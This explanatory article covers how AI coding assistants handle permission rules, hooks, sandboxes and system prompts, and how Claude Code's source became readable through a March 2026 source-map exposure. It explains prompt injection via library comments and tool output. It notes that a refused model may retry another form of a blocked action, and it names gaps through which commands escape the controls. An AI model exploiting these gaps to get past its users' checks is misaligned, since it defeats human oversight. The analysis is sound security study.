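# What the source code of AI coding assistants shows about permissions, sandboxes and system prompts

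## The parts of a coding assistant and which of them can be read

An AI coding assistant is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing test", and carries it out by reading and editing a software project's files and running commands. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI all do this from the developer's terminal. Their language models run on the vendors' servers, but most of the rest is an ordinary program on the developer's computer. Anyone can read the source code of several of these programs. The vendor usually publishes it, but Claude Code's became readable through an exposure in March 2026.

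A reader of the source code can see which commands the assistant runs without asking, what it can reach on the disk and what standing instructions the model receives. Vendors' documents often omit these details. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used AI agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. The 30 include Claude Code, but most of the others are chat, browser and business products, so the count describes the industry more than it describes coding assistants.

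### The model and the harness

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven assistants. It defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. The harness runs the loop that alternates between the model and the machine, and it contains the tools, the permission checks, the code that sets up a sandbox, and much of the text that the model receives.

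The core of Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness, is roughly 100 lines of code, while Codex had grown to about 1.1 million lines by July 2026. Yet Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on a standard set of bug-fixing tasks fall in the same range as those of much larger systems, though the comparison is loose because the developers reported the scores themselves and used different models. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that most of the code in the commercial products handles safety, the user interface, extensions and connections to other programs rather than the task itself.

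The model only produces text and cannot open a file or start a program. To "run the tests", it produces a tool call, which is a structured request to act, and the harness carries it out. Every action on the developer's machine therefore passes through the harness, so its code is the natural place to look for limits on those actions.

### One request through the loop

When a developer types "fix the failing test", the harness first assembles a prompt that ends with those four words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what OpenAI's program puts before them. Codex sends a system prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions to the model, and a list of the available tools and their arguments. One recent version of the system prompt begins "You are Codex, a coding agent based on GPT-5". Codex then adds a description of the sandbox and of when to ask the user for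 permission, any instructions that the user or the project has saved in files, and a note of the current folder.

The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call. In Bolin's example, the call specifies the tool `shell`, the command `cat README.md` (which prints a file) and the folder to run it in. It also includes an identifier so the harness can match the result to the call. For a failing test in a JavaScript project, the first command would probably be `npm test`, which runs the project's tests.

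The harness then decides whether to run the tool call. Claude Code first runs any hooks, which are commands that the user or the project has set to run at fixed points. A team might write a hook that blocks any shell command mentioning its production database. A hook can refuse a call, but according to Anthropic, its approval does not override a rule that denies the call or refers it to the user. Claude Code next checks its permission rules, which are patterns that allow a kind of tool call, deny it or refer it to the user. For example, a developer who adds `Bash(npm test *)` to the allowed list will not be asked whether to run the tests.

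If no rule settles the matter, the result depends on the permission mode, a setting for the whole session. In manual mode, the harness displays the command and asks the developer whether to run it. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in a separate model call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in recent versions.

The loop continues after a refusal. The model receives a rejection message in place of the result, and it then "typically attempts a different approach" or reports that it is stuck, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. If a rule blocks one form of an action but misses another, the model may try the other form a moment later, even with no attacker involved, because it is still working on the task.

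If the call passes, the harness runs the command, possibly inside a sandbox, which limits what the command can read, write or reach over the network. The operating system or a container enforces these limits. In a typical sandbox, the tests could write files only in the project folder. The harness then adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. In Anthropic's worked example, the first test run shows three failures. The model reads the source file and its test file in the second round, then edits the source and runs the tests again in the third. All three pass, so the model answers in plain text with no tool call, and the loop stops. Anthropic sets no limit on rounds or cost by default, and a large task can take dozens of tool calls.

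MCP servers and subagents extend this loop. An MCP server is a program that supplies extra tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. In Bolin's example, a weather server adds a forecast tool, which appears in the model's list of tools next to the shell. A subagent is a second run of the loop with its own conversation. The main assistant might use one to search a large codebase and return a short summary of where the relevant files are.

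### What runs on the machine and what stays with the vendor

| Part | Where it runs | What its source code can show |
|---|---|---|
| Loop, file tools, shell tool | Developer's machine | How each step works |
| Permission rules and hooks | Developer's machine | Which calls run, stop or wait for the user |
| Sandbox | Harness sets it up, operating system enforces it | Which limits the harness requests |
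| System prompt | Harness assembles it, sometimes from text fetched from a server | The text in that version, which the vendor may since have replaced |
| Settings delivered by the vendor's server | Harness applies them | What a setting can change, though not its current value |
| Model and provider's misuse filters | Vendor's servers | Nothing directly |

The Codex client resends the whole conversation with each request instead of relying on the server to store it. Bolin says this keeps requests self-contained and serves customers who do not want their data stored. As a result, nearly everything sent to the model first passes through a program on the developer's computer, where the developer can inspect it.

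Some parts cannot be read in the client's source code. OpenAI's server controls the content of the system-level message at the start of the prompt, which is separate from the client's instructions. The server sends records of the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form, so the client stores and returns text that it cannot display. When a conversation grows too long, the server can replace it with a shorter version, which also contains an encrypted item. Some tools, such as web search, are part of the vendor's service, not the program on the user's machine.

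Material can also move from one side to the other. In January 2026 Bolin described the instructions for each Codex model as files in the public repository that ship with the program. Barbaste and colleagues found that the July release refreshes those instructions from an OpenAI server and keeps the bundled copy as a fallback, so OpenAI can change them without releasing new software. The July source shows how the program gets the instructions and what the fallback contains, but the wording in use on a given day may be different. Configuration can also come from a server. For example, a company can require the sandbox for all its developers through settings that Anthropic's servers deliver.

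The source code shows almost nothing about how assistants refuse harmful requests. Barbaste and colleagues found no instruction to refuse harmful requests as such in any of the eleven system prompts. The prompts warn about operational accidents, such as destructive commands and exposed secrets, and leave misuse to the model's training and any filters the provider runs. An assistant may therefore refuse to write malware even if its harness never mentions malware.

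### The user's access and strangers' text

A coding assistant normally acts with the access of the person who started it. As Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A developer's account can usually publish code and log in to servers, and the keys for both are often stored in well-known places on the disk. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that even with Claude Code's sandbox switched on, the default settings let commands read cloud credentials and the folder of login keys.

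The assistant also reads text that its user did not write. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) lists web pages, tool results and pull-request comments (other people's remarks on a proposed code change) among the places instructions to the model can come from. A prompt injection occurs when the model treats such text as an instruction. For example, a downloaded library might contain a comment with instructions for any AI assistant that reads it to send the project's passwords to an outside address.

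The harness can't easily filter this out, because the request and the stranger's text end up in the same prompt. Codex labels each message with a role, and Bolin explains that the role indicates how much weight the content should have. But the model has learned to apply that weight, more or less reliably, and no code compares the two texts and discards the one with less authority.

In a chatbot without tools, an injected instruction can spoil an answer, but in a coding assistant it can also turn into a tool call that runs with the developer's credentials. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *How we approach security* made users responsible for reviewing proposed commands before approving them. Users can do this only if they see the commands, and in auto mode a classifier now does most of the reviewing.

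### Instructions, checks and boundaries

People use the word "guardrail" for three quite different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

The weakest control is an instruction, which is text asking the model to do something or to refrain. For example, the description of the editing tool in OpenCode, an open-source assistant, tells the model that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues searched the tool's source for code that would make the edit fail and found none. They call prompt text "a behavioral wish, not a mechanism". Anthropic likewise writes that instructions in CLAUDE.md, the file in which a project records its conventions for Claude Code, shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the program allows. The model may nearly always follow such instructions, but experiments are needed to measure how often, since the source code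 shows the wording but not how the model responds to it.

A check is code in the harness that examines a tool call before it runs. It does not depend on the model following instructions, and it can apply to every kind of tool. Its weakness is that it judges an action from a description. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project has defined as its tests, but a rule that allows the command checks only the name. A rule that forbids a program may miss some uses of it, because a program can often be started in several ways, so Anthropic warns that a rule on shell commands "isn't a security boundary around the program". A model that reviews tool calls can consider context that a fixed pattern would miss, but it also decides before the command runs. Anthropic describes its own classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary".

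With a boundary, the operating system restricts the running process and any programs it starts, regardless of the command's name or why the model chose it. If an allowed test script tries to overwrite a file outside the project, the write fails.

Soldani sorts these controls somewhat differently. He counts four layers, separating a sandbox around commands from isolation of the whole environment. He calls instructions advisory and the other three layers enforced, and he considers confusion between the layers the most common cause of losing control of an agent. The split between advisory and enforced is sound, but it groups permission rules with the sandbox, and the two fail in different ways. Even a perfectly enforced permission rule can rest on a wrong assumption about what a command will do.

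Sandboxes fail mostly because of what they don't cover. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files run inside the harness, where permission rules govern them, and the University of Vermont cautions in its guidance that a control on one of these paths does not automatically cover the other. Bolin notes that Codex likewise does not sandbox tools from MCP servers, which must supply their own protection. The harness must also enable the sandbox. According to Anthropic, if software the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands unsandboxed.

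## How the source code became readable

Anyone can follow published code from version to version, but Claude Code's readable source comes from a single release. To study any later version, outsiders have had to take apart the shipped program or record what it sends.

### Published code, and Google's move away from it

OpenAI released Codex CLI in April 2025 and Google released Gemini CLI that June, both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code. Mistral published its terminal assistant, Vibe, under the same licence in December 2025. Microsoft released the code of Copilot Chat, the assistant in its VS Code editor, under the similarly permissive MIT licence in June 2025, and that code is now in the VS Code repository. But Barbaste and colleagues list Copilot CLI, the terminal assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, as closed source.

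A public repository keeps its history as well as the current code. Each saved version, or commit, has its own identifier, so a researcher describing a permission check can cite the exact commit and others can fetch the same files.

A repository named after a product may not contain the product's source code. Anthropic has a repository for Claude Code, but bits-bytes-nn's *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) counted about 279 files in it, all scripts and settings. The agent loop, the tools and the permission system were missing.

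A company can also replace an open-source assistant with a closed one. In May 2026 Google announced that the closed-source Antigravity CLI would replace Gemini CLI, and on 18 June it stopped serving consumers through Gemini CLI. Enterprise customers kept their access and still receive updates. Google can't withdraw the code it has already published, and Alibaba's Qwen Code is built on a copy of it, but outsiders can't read the source code of the program Google now offers consumers. Barbaste and colleagues studied version 0.50.0 of Gemini CLI, which they describe as the last major open state of that line. Google may have carried much of the design over to Antigravity CLI, but readers of their study can only guess whether its findings apply to the new program.

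### How a debugging file exposed Claude Code

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, the public registry where developers download JavaScript packages. On 31 March 2026, security researcher Chaofan Shou posted on X that version 2.1.88 included a source map that anyone could use to recover the original code.

Anthropic's programmers write Claude Code in many files of TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with added type labels. Before a release, a program called a bundler joins these files into one, removes the comments and shortens the names, so that a variable called `permissionDecision` might become `a`. The result runs just as well but is very hard to read. If it crashes, the error report may give the location as line 1, column 48,293, which is almost no help to a programmer. A source map lets debugging tools translate that position back into a line in one of the original files.

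Kuberwastaken (2026), in *Claude Code's Entire Source Code Got Leaked via a Sourcemap in npm*, sets out the format. The map is a text file with three main parts:

- `sources` lists the names of the original files.
- `sourcesContent` holds the full text of each file, in the same order.
- `mappings` connects positions in the compressed program to positions in the originals.

A short script can recover the code without decompiling it, by writing each block of text to disk under the matching name in the list. If the first name is `../src/main.tsx`, the first block is that file, with its comments and original identifiers.

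The `sourcesContent` part is optional. A map without it gives only the locations of the original files, and a reader has to fetch them from there. Reports of the exposure differ on which kind of map this was. Kuberwastaken describes the text as being inside the file, but NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) reports that the map pointed to files in Anthropic's cloud storage, where anyone could download them. However, the article also cites another outlet as saying that the map held the complete code of 1,906 files.

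The first account is more likely. Anthropic told VentureBeat (2026) that a release "included some internal source code", which fits a map with the text inside it. The map's size fits too. The file with Claude Code's main loop, `query.ts`, has 1,729 lines by bits-bytes-nn's count, and *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 68 kilobytes, or about 39 bytes a line. At that rate, half a million lines need around 20 megabytes. The map was 59.8 megabytes, enough to hold those lines, the text of bundled libraries and the position data. The cloud-storage version may have started with Shou's post, which linked to a hosted archive of the code, but that is a guess. Fully confirming either account would require the original package.

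The published line counts also differ. Liu and colleagues, who worked from the recovered files, give about 512,000 lines in 1,884 files, and VentureBeat reports the same line count. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) gives 600,000, and a count of about 163,000 has also circulated. Different counting rules might explain the low figure, but 512,000 has the best support. Bits-bytes-nn's total of more than 4,600 files probably includes third-party libraries that Anthropic bundled with its own code.

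The reports date the release to 31 March. VentureBeat places it that morning, before Shou's post at 4:23 a.m. US Eastern time. That was 1:23 a.m. at Anthropic's headquarters in California, so a release two hours earlier would have gone out on 30 March local time. The exposure was new when Shou found it. According to OhMyGeek!'s *¡Otra vez! Claude Code filtra su código fuente por error en npm* (2026), the previous day's version had no source map, and the package grew from 17 to 31 megabytes between the two versions.

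### Anthropic's explanation and the exposure of 2025

Anthropic called the event "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it exposed no customer data or credentials. The package did not contain the model either. In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, Nolan (2026) quotes Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, who thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this.

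A public release included a 60-megabyte debugging file, which the safeguards didn't catch, if they ran as normal. Kuberwastaken suspects that the bundler, Bun, creates source maps unless someone turns them off, and that nobody excluded the file from the package. Boris Cherny, an engineer on Claude Code, said the cause was a developer's error, not a fault in the tools, according to Engineer's Codex. He added that the process needed fixing, not the person.

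An early version of Claude Code had also exposed its original code. Staufer and colleagues date Anthropic's first release of the tool to 24 February 2025, and Nolan reports that the exposure happened that same month, which puts it within days of the launch. NDTV says that the cause was another source map, and that Anthropic removed the old version from npm and deleted the map. Thirteen months later, when the product was much larger, Anthropic released the same kind of file again.

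### Takedowns, mirrors and Claw Code

Within hours of Shou's post, developers had copied the code to GitHub, and one early archive had 1,900 forks (copies under other users' accounts) on the first day. Anthropic sent GitHub takedown notices under US copyright law, one dated 31 March, against repositories that held the original files. Someone also put a modified copy, without its usage reporting and security guardrails, on IPFS, a storage network spread over many computers. It is unclear whether a takedown notice can have any effect there.

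The best-known descendant is Claw Code. Its creator, who goes by realsigridjin, cloned the exposed repository and used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the program in Python. A Rust version followed. Engineer's Codex found that direct copies were gone from GitHub but Claw Code was still up, with more than 75,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). By July, Barbaste and colleagues put the count at around 100,000.

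The project describes itself as a clean-room rewrite. In a traditional clean room, one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original builds from the specification. One person working with a copy of the source and a coding assistant doesn't obviously meet that standard, and Engineer's Codex notes that no court has ruled on this method.

Whatever its legal position, Claw Code is poor evidence about Claude Code, because a rewrite can keep the general design and still change the condition that decides whether a command runs. Readers can also mistake a rewrite for the original. Kuberwastaken's article discusses Anthropic's TypeScript files by name, but many of its links now lead to a Rust rewrite. The link for `main.tsx`, for example, leads to `main.rs`.

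### Reading the shipped program and its traffic

Readers can learn a lot about an assistant without any leak. A bundler can shorten variable names, but it has to preserve any text that the program shows to the user or sends to the model. Engineer's Codex points out that much of Claude Code's system prompt had already been in the npm package, where anyone who opened the file could read it. The source map added the original names, the comments and the division into files, which make it far easier to follow how a permission check works.

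Recording the traffic gives a different view. A developer can route the harness's requests through a program on the same computer that saves a copy. The recording shows what one version sent on one occasion, including any text that it had just fetched from the vendor's server. But it contains nothing about branches of the code that didn't run. If no rule blocked a command during the session, the recording will not reveal how the rules work. (Some people simply ask the assistant to recite its prompt, which relies on the model to repeat it accurately.)

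According to Engineer's Codex, Claude Code's JavaScript puts a placeholder into its requests, and lower-level compiled code replaces it with a computed value before sending, apparently to prove that the request comes from the genuine program. The placeholder is visible in the JavaScript and the final value would appear in a recording of the request, but neither shows how the value is computed. The mechanism is controlled by a build setting, so it may not be active in every release.

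Claude Code has become harder to unpack. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic was recommending an installer that delivers a standalone binary, a compiled program, rather than a JavaScript file. Text in a binary often stays readable, but the logic around it takes much more work to reconstruct. Still, researchers can repeat these methods on every new version, while the exposed source covers only version 2.1.88.

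### How the source-code studies worked

Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (April 2026) excludes Claude Code because Anthropic ships it as a compiled binary and has published no source repository for it. In another academic paper from the same month, Liu and colleagues base their entire analysis on the source code of version 2.1.88, which they call "publicly available". They state that they used no confidential or unauthorised material and that the rights belong to Anthropic.

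Rombaut began with 22 candidates and kept 13 open-source agents, each at a fixed commit. He compared them on twelve dimensions, such as how the loop runs and what tools the model gets, and tied each claim to a file and line number so that readers can check it. This approach limited his coverage. He excluded Cursor and Windsurf for the same reason as Claude Code, and Barbaste and colleagues observe that his selection leans towards systems built for benchmarks. They add that his dimensions cover command isolation but not permission systems more broadly.

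Liu and colleagues studied one product, Claude Code, in depth. They sort their claims by whether the evidence comes from Anthropic's documents, from named files and functions in the code, or from community analysis or their own inference. They rate the code as the strongest evidence. Sorting claims this way also lets them separate what Anthropic says Claude Code does from what the code contains, which can differ.

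Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven assistants at fixed versions, nearly all from July 2026. For Claude Code, they used what they call a "circulated source snapshot". They had kept the versions from an earlier edition of their study, so they could also compare the same programs three months apart. They warn that their line counts show only rough scale, and that their account of events in the industry is based on announcements rather than code.

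| Study | What it covers | Claude Code | How a reader can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rombaut | 13 open-source agents at fixed commits | Left out | Open the cited line in a public repository |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude Code, with OpenClaw for comparison | Version 2.1.88 | Find a surviving copy of the exposed source |
| Barbaste and colleagues | 11 assistants, nearly all July 2026 releases | March 2026 snapshot | Public repositories for most, a surviving copy for Claude Code |

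*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) is a still broader study of recurring design decisions across 70 public projects. A survey like this can show that a kind of control is common, but finding out whether one product's control has a gap requires reading that product's code closely.

Relying on an unofficial copy is a weakness because it could be incomplete or altered. The reported sizes of `main.tsx` offer slight reassurance. Kuberwastaken gives 785KB and Liu and colleagues give 804KB, which are the same size if the first figure counts 1,024 bytes to the kilobyte and the second counts 1,000. Anthropic also confirmed that the release contained internal code, which makes a wholesale fake very unlikely. A particular mirror could still contain an edited line.

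### The 1.6% figure

The most quoted figure about Claude Code's source is an estimate that 1.6% of it is "AI decision logic" and the other 98.4% is infrastructure. Semafor's *Research pulls back curtain on Claude* presents this as a finding of Liu and colleagues' paper, but the paper credits it to "community analysis". It doesn't name the analysts or give a counting method beside the figure, so the estimate falls in the weakest class of evidence under the paper's own scheme.

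It isn't clear what the 1.6% includes. It would be about 8,200 of the 512,000 lines, but the main loop file has only 1,729 (0.3%), so the estimate must cover several other files as well. Those files may or may not contain the text of the prompts or the code that has a second model review commands.

The name is a larger problem, because the model, which decides how to fix a bug, is not in the codebase at all. A single line that sends the model a request can affect the outcome more than thousands of lines that draw the terminal window. The "infrastructure" also contains the permission rules. The figure does not mean that 1.6% of the product is AI, or that 98.4% of its behaviour is predictable.

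The figure is believable as a rough estimate of where the programming effort went, and it agrees with what Barbaste and colleagues found in other commercial assistants.

### Old snapshots, unused code and machine readers

Barbaste and colleagues compare Claude Code as it stood in March with versions of its rivals from July. By July, users were running Claude Code 2.1.206, 118 version numbers after the exposed one, and Barbaste and colleagues warn that it may differ from the source they read. If their tables show a feature in Codex but not in Claude Code, Anthropic may have added it since.

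These programs change so quickly that Barbaste and colleagues had to substantially revise three of their general observations when they updated their study from April to July. Codex, for instance, had adopted Claude Code's hook names word for word. The researchers could see such changes in the open projects, but they had no newer source code for Claude Code.

At least one important default has changed since the snapshot. Liu and colleagues write that, by default, version 2.1.88 of Claude Code asks the user before acting. Interactive sessions now default to auto mode, so someone who relied on the March source alone would be wrong about who usually approves a command. The snapshot is more reliable evidence of how a mechanism was built than of which settings users have today.

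Even in March, some of the recovered code did not run on users' machines. Feature flags can remove a function when Anthropic builds the program. With `TRANSCRIPT_CLASSIFIER` off, for example, the build contains no auto-mode classifier. The number of tools also varies, from three in a simple mode to more than 40 in a full internal build. Kuberwastaken adds that the source map contained code the bundler had cut from the public version, because a source map can carry whole original files. Liu and colleagues accept that they can't confirm from the source which flags were on, how often a function ran or what the designers intended.

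The first reports often claimed more than the code supported. The code contained the codename Capybara but didn't establish what it referred to, and VentureBeat took it to be a variant of Claude 4.6. Nolan had seen a draft of Anthropic's announcement, which described Capybara as a new class of model above Opus, until then the company's largest.

The amount of code is another difficulty. Barbaste and colleagues studied about four million lines, which would take one person roughly two working years to read once at a thousand lines an hour. They disclose that Claude helped with the analysis and drafting, so for part of the study one of Anthropic's models was reading the code of Anthropic's product and its competitors' products. This could introduce bias, but ordinary mistakes seem the greater risk. For example, a model may describe a function from its name and comments and miss a later condition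 that changes what the function does.

If a study says that a certain file contains a certain check, a reader can verify this by opening the file. A claim that no such check exists is harder to verify, because the code could be anywhere in the program under an unexpected name. One such claim is the finding that nothing in OpenCode enforces its "read before editing" instruction. Its reliability depends on how thorough the search was, whether a person or a model did it. The most direct way to confirm the finding would be to run the program and try to edit a file that the model has not read.

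## How permission rules decide whether a command runs

A permission system decides when an assistant may act without asking its user. Course slides from UT Austin distinguish this from what a running command can access. In Codex, `approval_policy` controls when the assistant asks, and `sandbox_mode` controls what a command can access. Most assistants use permission rules and a permission mode to decide when to ask.

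### From tool call to answer in Claude Code

Before the model in Claude Code can try to run a command such as `npm install express`, which downloads a library into a JavaScript project, Claude Code filters the list of tools it sends to the model. If the user has denied the whole shell tool by adding `Bash` to the deny list, Claude Code leaves that tool out. Liu and colleagues traced this step in version 2.1.88 to the function `filterToolsByDenyRules()`. A narrower denial such as `Bash(rm *)` keeps the shell available and blocks only the commands that match.

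When the call arrives, Claude Code runs any hooks that the user or project has registered for the `PreToolUse` event. A hook can block the call, require a prompt, approve the call or change its arguments. For example, a team might use a hook to add the option that stops npm packages from running their own install scripts. If a hook exits with code 2, Claude Code blocks the call without checking the permission rules.

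Otherwise it looks for a matching rule, checking deny rules first, then ask rules (which require a prompt), then allow rules. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the permission mode applies just before the allow rules. In `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips nearly all prompts, deny rules therefore still hold, but allow rules have no effect because the mode has already approved the call.

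If the call reaches the user in Manual mode, they can approve it once, approve it for the future or refuse. If they refuse with a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and continues the task. A refusal without a comment normally ends the turn. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of prompts, which the company gives as one reason for having a second model do the reviewing.

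### Which rule wins

Rules often overlap, and the products resolve these conflicts differently. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and gives no preference to a more specific rule. If a user denies `Bash(aws *)` and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, Claude Code still can't list the user's cloud storage. The same order applies across all settings files, so a project's allow rule can't permit something the user has denied. To make an exception, the user has to narrow the deny rule.

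Claude Code also applies deny rules more broadly than allow rules. A shell command can begin by setting a variable, as in `FOO=bar npm test`. A deny rule ignores any such setting and matches the rest of the command, but an allow rule does this only if the variable is on a short list of harmless ones. When a path is a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, an allow rule must match both the link and its target, while a deny rule needs to match only one of them. This bias is sensible because blocking some harmless work is better than running something the user never agreed to.

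Mods are the one exception to the rule that denials win. A mod is an extension whose code runs inside Claude Code, and it can answer a permission check after the hooks have run. Soldani warns that on an individual account, on a computer without company-managed settings, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook has blocked. With managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login, the denial stands by default. An individual user who installs a mod therefore trusts it with the whole permission system.

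OpenCode instead applies the last rule that matches. Each rule has a permission, a pattern and an action. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the defaults come first, followed by the built-in agent's rules, the user's configuration, rules for a particular agent, and rules for the session. A user can easily make an exception by denying `git *` and allowing `git status *` on the next line, but reversing those lines blocks every git command. A session rule allowing `git push *` would also override the user's earlier denial of forced pushes, which can overwrite colleagues' work. Under Claude Code's order, the denial would still apply. OpenCode's order is convenient for one person with one list, but Claude Code's is safer when a company, a project and a user all add rules, because nobody can cancel a denial by accident.

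Codex's rules are written in Starlark, a configuration language that looks like Python. Each command rule gives the opening words of a command and one of three decisions: `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. (Other rules cover network hosts.) A rule for `git status` could look like this:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "status"],
    decision = "allow",
    match = [["git", "status", "--short"]],
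    not_match = [["git", "push"]],
)
```

The last two entries are tests. Codex checks them when it loads the file, so `git status --short` has to match the pattern and `git push` must not. If someone later shortened the pattern to `["git"]`, the rule would also cover pushes. The second test would then fail, and they would find the mistake while editing the rules, before an agent had pushed anything.

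Because the pattern is a list of whole words, a rule for `ls` can't match `lsof`, a different program. In Claude Code, `Bash(ls*)` matches both, so whoever writes the rule has to remember the space in `Bash(ls *)` to exclude `lsof`. Tests like Codex's would also help catch a missing space.

Barbaste and colleagues printed Codex's rules in TOML format in their April edition, but corrected this in the July edition, saying that the rules had been in Starlark throughout.

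### Modes and profiles

Rules cover particular commands, and the mode determines what happens to most others. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe have similar sets of modes, which Vibe calls profiles.

| What the assistant may do | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Mistral Vibe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and plan, without editing the source | `plan` | `PLAN` | `plan`, `chat` |
| Ask before most changes | Manual (`default`) | `DEFAULT` | `default` |
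| Edit files freely, ask before most commands | `acceptEdits` | `AUTO_EDIT` | `accept-edits` |
| Act after a second model's review | `auto` | – | – |
| Refuse whatever would need a prompt | `dontAsk` | – | – |
| Run nearly everything | `bypassPermissions` | `YOLO` | `auto-approve` |

Liu and colleagues found a seventh mode in Claude Code's source, `bubble`, which users can't select. It passes a subagent's permission request to the user's terminal.

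Mode names can be misleading. Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode also approves seven shell commands inside the project folder, including `rm`, which deletes files. Mistral is more explicit and labels its `accept-edits` profile "destructive".

The products also implement planning modes differently. Gemini CLI gives the model the full list of tools but lets it use only the read-only ones, and the model needs the user's approval to leave the mode. OpenCode's plan mode consists only of a reminder in the prompt and permission rules that deny edits to everything except plan files. Codex now also offers a choice between Plan and Default, so all four model companies in Barbaste and colleagues' study ship a read-only planning mode.

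A Vibe profile sets each tool to always run, ask or never run, and further checks can make that setting stricter. Whatever the profile, the tool that writes files asks before changing a `.env` file, which often contains passwords. Vibe has no sandbox or model reviewer, so it relies on these checks, the user's hooks and the prompts for protection.

A project can't switch on the riskiest modes by itself, because Claude Code ignores the value if the project's settings file sets the mode to `auto` or `bypassPermissions`. Modes that skip permission prompts usually still keep a few limits. In `bypassPermissions`, for example, Claude Code still prompts by default before it deletes a critical location such as the user's home folder.

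Hermes, an open-source assistant from Nous Research, has a fixed list of twelve command patterns that it blocks even when the user starts it with `--yolo`, the option that skips approval questions. The list includes commands that erase the whole file system, format a disk, write directly over a disk, start copies of themselves until the machine stops responding, or shut down the machine. Hermes also reads the `--yolo` setting only once, when the approval code loads, so that a malicious add-on can't switch it on during a session.

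Ordinary coding tasks don't need these commands, so blocking them hardly inconveniences the user. The list protects against damage to the machine, but it doesn't prevent password theft, which takes only an ordinary command that reads a file.

### One command line in three assistants

The line `git status; git push` illustrates these differences. The semicolon makes the shell run the first command and then the second. `git status` lists which files have changed, and `git push` sends the project's saved changes to a server, where colleagues or the public may see them.

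With only the rule above in place, Codex allows `git status` when it is run alone. `git push` alone matches no rule, so whether it runs depends on the approval setting. The sandbox may also block network access, which would make the push fail even if it starts. The rule format doesn't determine what happens when the two commands are joined on one line. The harness has to split them before comparing each with the rule, because otherwise the push could be allowed as extra words after `git status`. Codex's code is public, so anyone who relies on such a rule can check this step.

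A lasting permission for the push would be another prefix rule. The pattern `["git", "push"]` covers every push to every server. Adding the server `origin` and the branch `main` would limit the rule to commands that start with `git push origin main`, but a forced push could still match because the force option can come at the end.

**OpenCode.** On a fresh install, OpenCode runs the whole line without asking, because it allows nearly everything inside the project by default. Suppose the user has set git commands to ask. OpenCode parses the line with tree-sitter, a library that works out the grammatical structure of code, so it can recognise two separate commands. It uses the exact text of a command as the pattern it asks about.

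When a user answers "always allow" in OpenCode, the saved permission covers more than the exact command they approved. OpenCode looks the command up in a table of about 130 entries that lists how many words are needed to identify each command. The number for `git` is two, so approving a `git push` command saves the permission `git push *`. The number for `npm run` is three, so a user who approves `npm run build` has not also approved `npm run deploy`.

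Barbaste and colleagues note that a language model generated this table, as stated in the code. If the entry for `git` were mistakenly one, a user who permanently approved a harmless `git status` would also have approved every `git push`.

Claude Code recognises the semicolon as one of seven separators and checks each part of the line. A line that joins `git status` and `git push` with a semicolon runs without a prompt only if both commands are allowed to run without one. `git status` is on a built-in list of read-only commands, so it needs no rule. `git push` is not on the list, so Manual mode asks the user and auto mode sends it to the classifier. If the user had denied `Bash(git push *)`, Claude Code would refuse the whole line, including `git status`.

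When the user chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule only for the parts of the command that needed approval. In Anthropic's example, `git status && npm test` produces a rule for `npm test` alone. Here Claude Code would presumably save `git push *`, the same grant as in OpenCode. It stores the rule in a local settings file for the repository, and the rule applies to later sessions there. But permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends, according to Anthropic.

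A user who meant to approve pushing one fix has therefore also approved all future ordinary pushes from that project. But Claude Code prints the pattern in the option, so the user can see which commands it covers. It offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow.

### What the text of a command leaves out

The text `git push` identifies the action fairly well, but for many commands the text is weak evidence of what will happen, because the shell interprets it and the programs it starts run only after the permission check.

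The simplest difficulty is compound commands, because a harness that checks only the start of a line would miss everything after the first separator. Commands can also sit inside loops or other commands, so Claude Code searches those places for anything that matches a deny or ask rule. If it can't parse a command completely, it doesn't treat the command as read-only and asks for approval. In Manual mode, it always prompts for commands of more than 10,000 characters, which are too long for it to analyze. Liu and colleagues cite a report that commands with more than 50 parts got one general prompt instead of separate checks against the deny rules, because checking every part had frozen the interface.

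The shell also rewrites a command before running it. It removes quotation marks, fills in variables and replaces a `*` with the names of matching files. The same command can therefore be written in many ways, and a simple comparison recognises only some of them. Hermes reverses several common disguises before it compares a command with its 47 patterns for dangerous commands. Claude Code also checks for a `*` that could expand to a file whose name looks like an option. With `find`, for instance, such a file could turn a search into a deletion, so Manual mode prompts the user.

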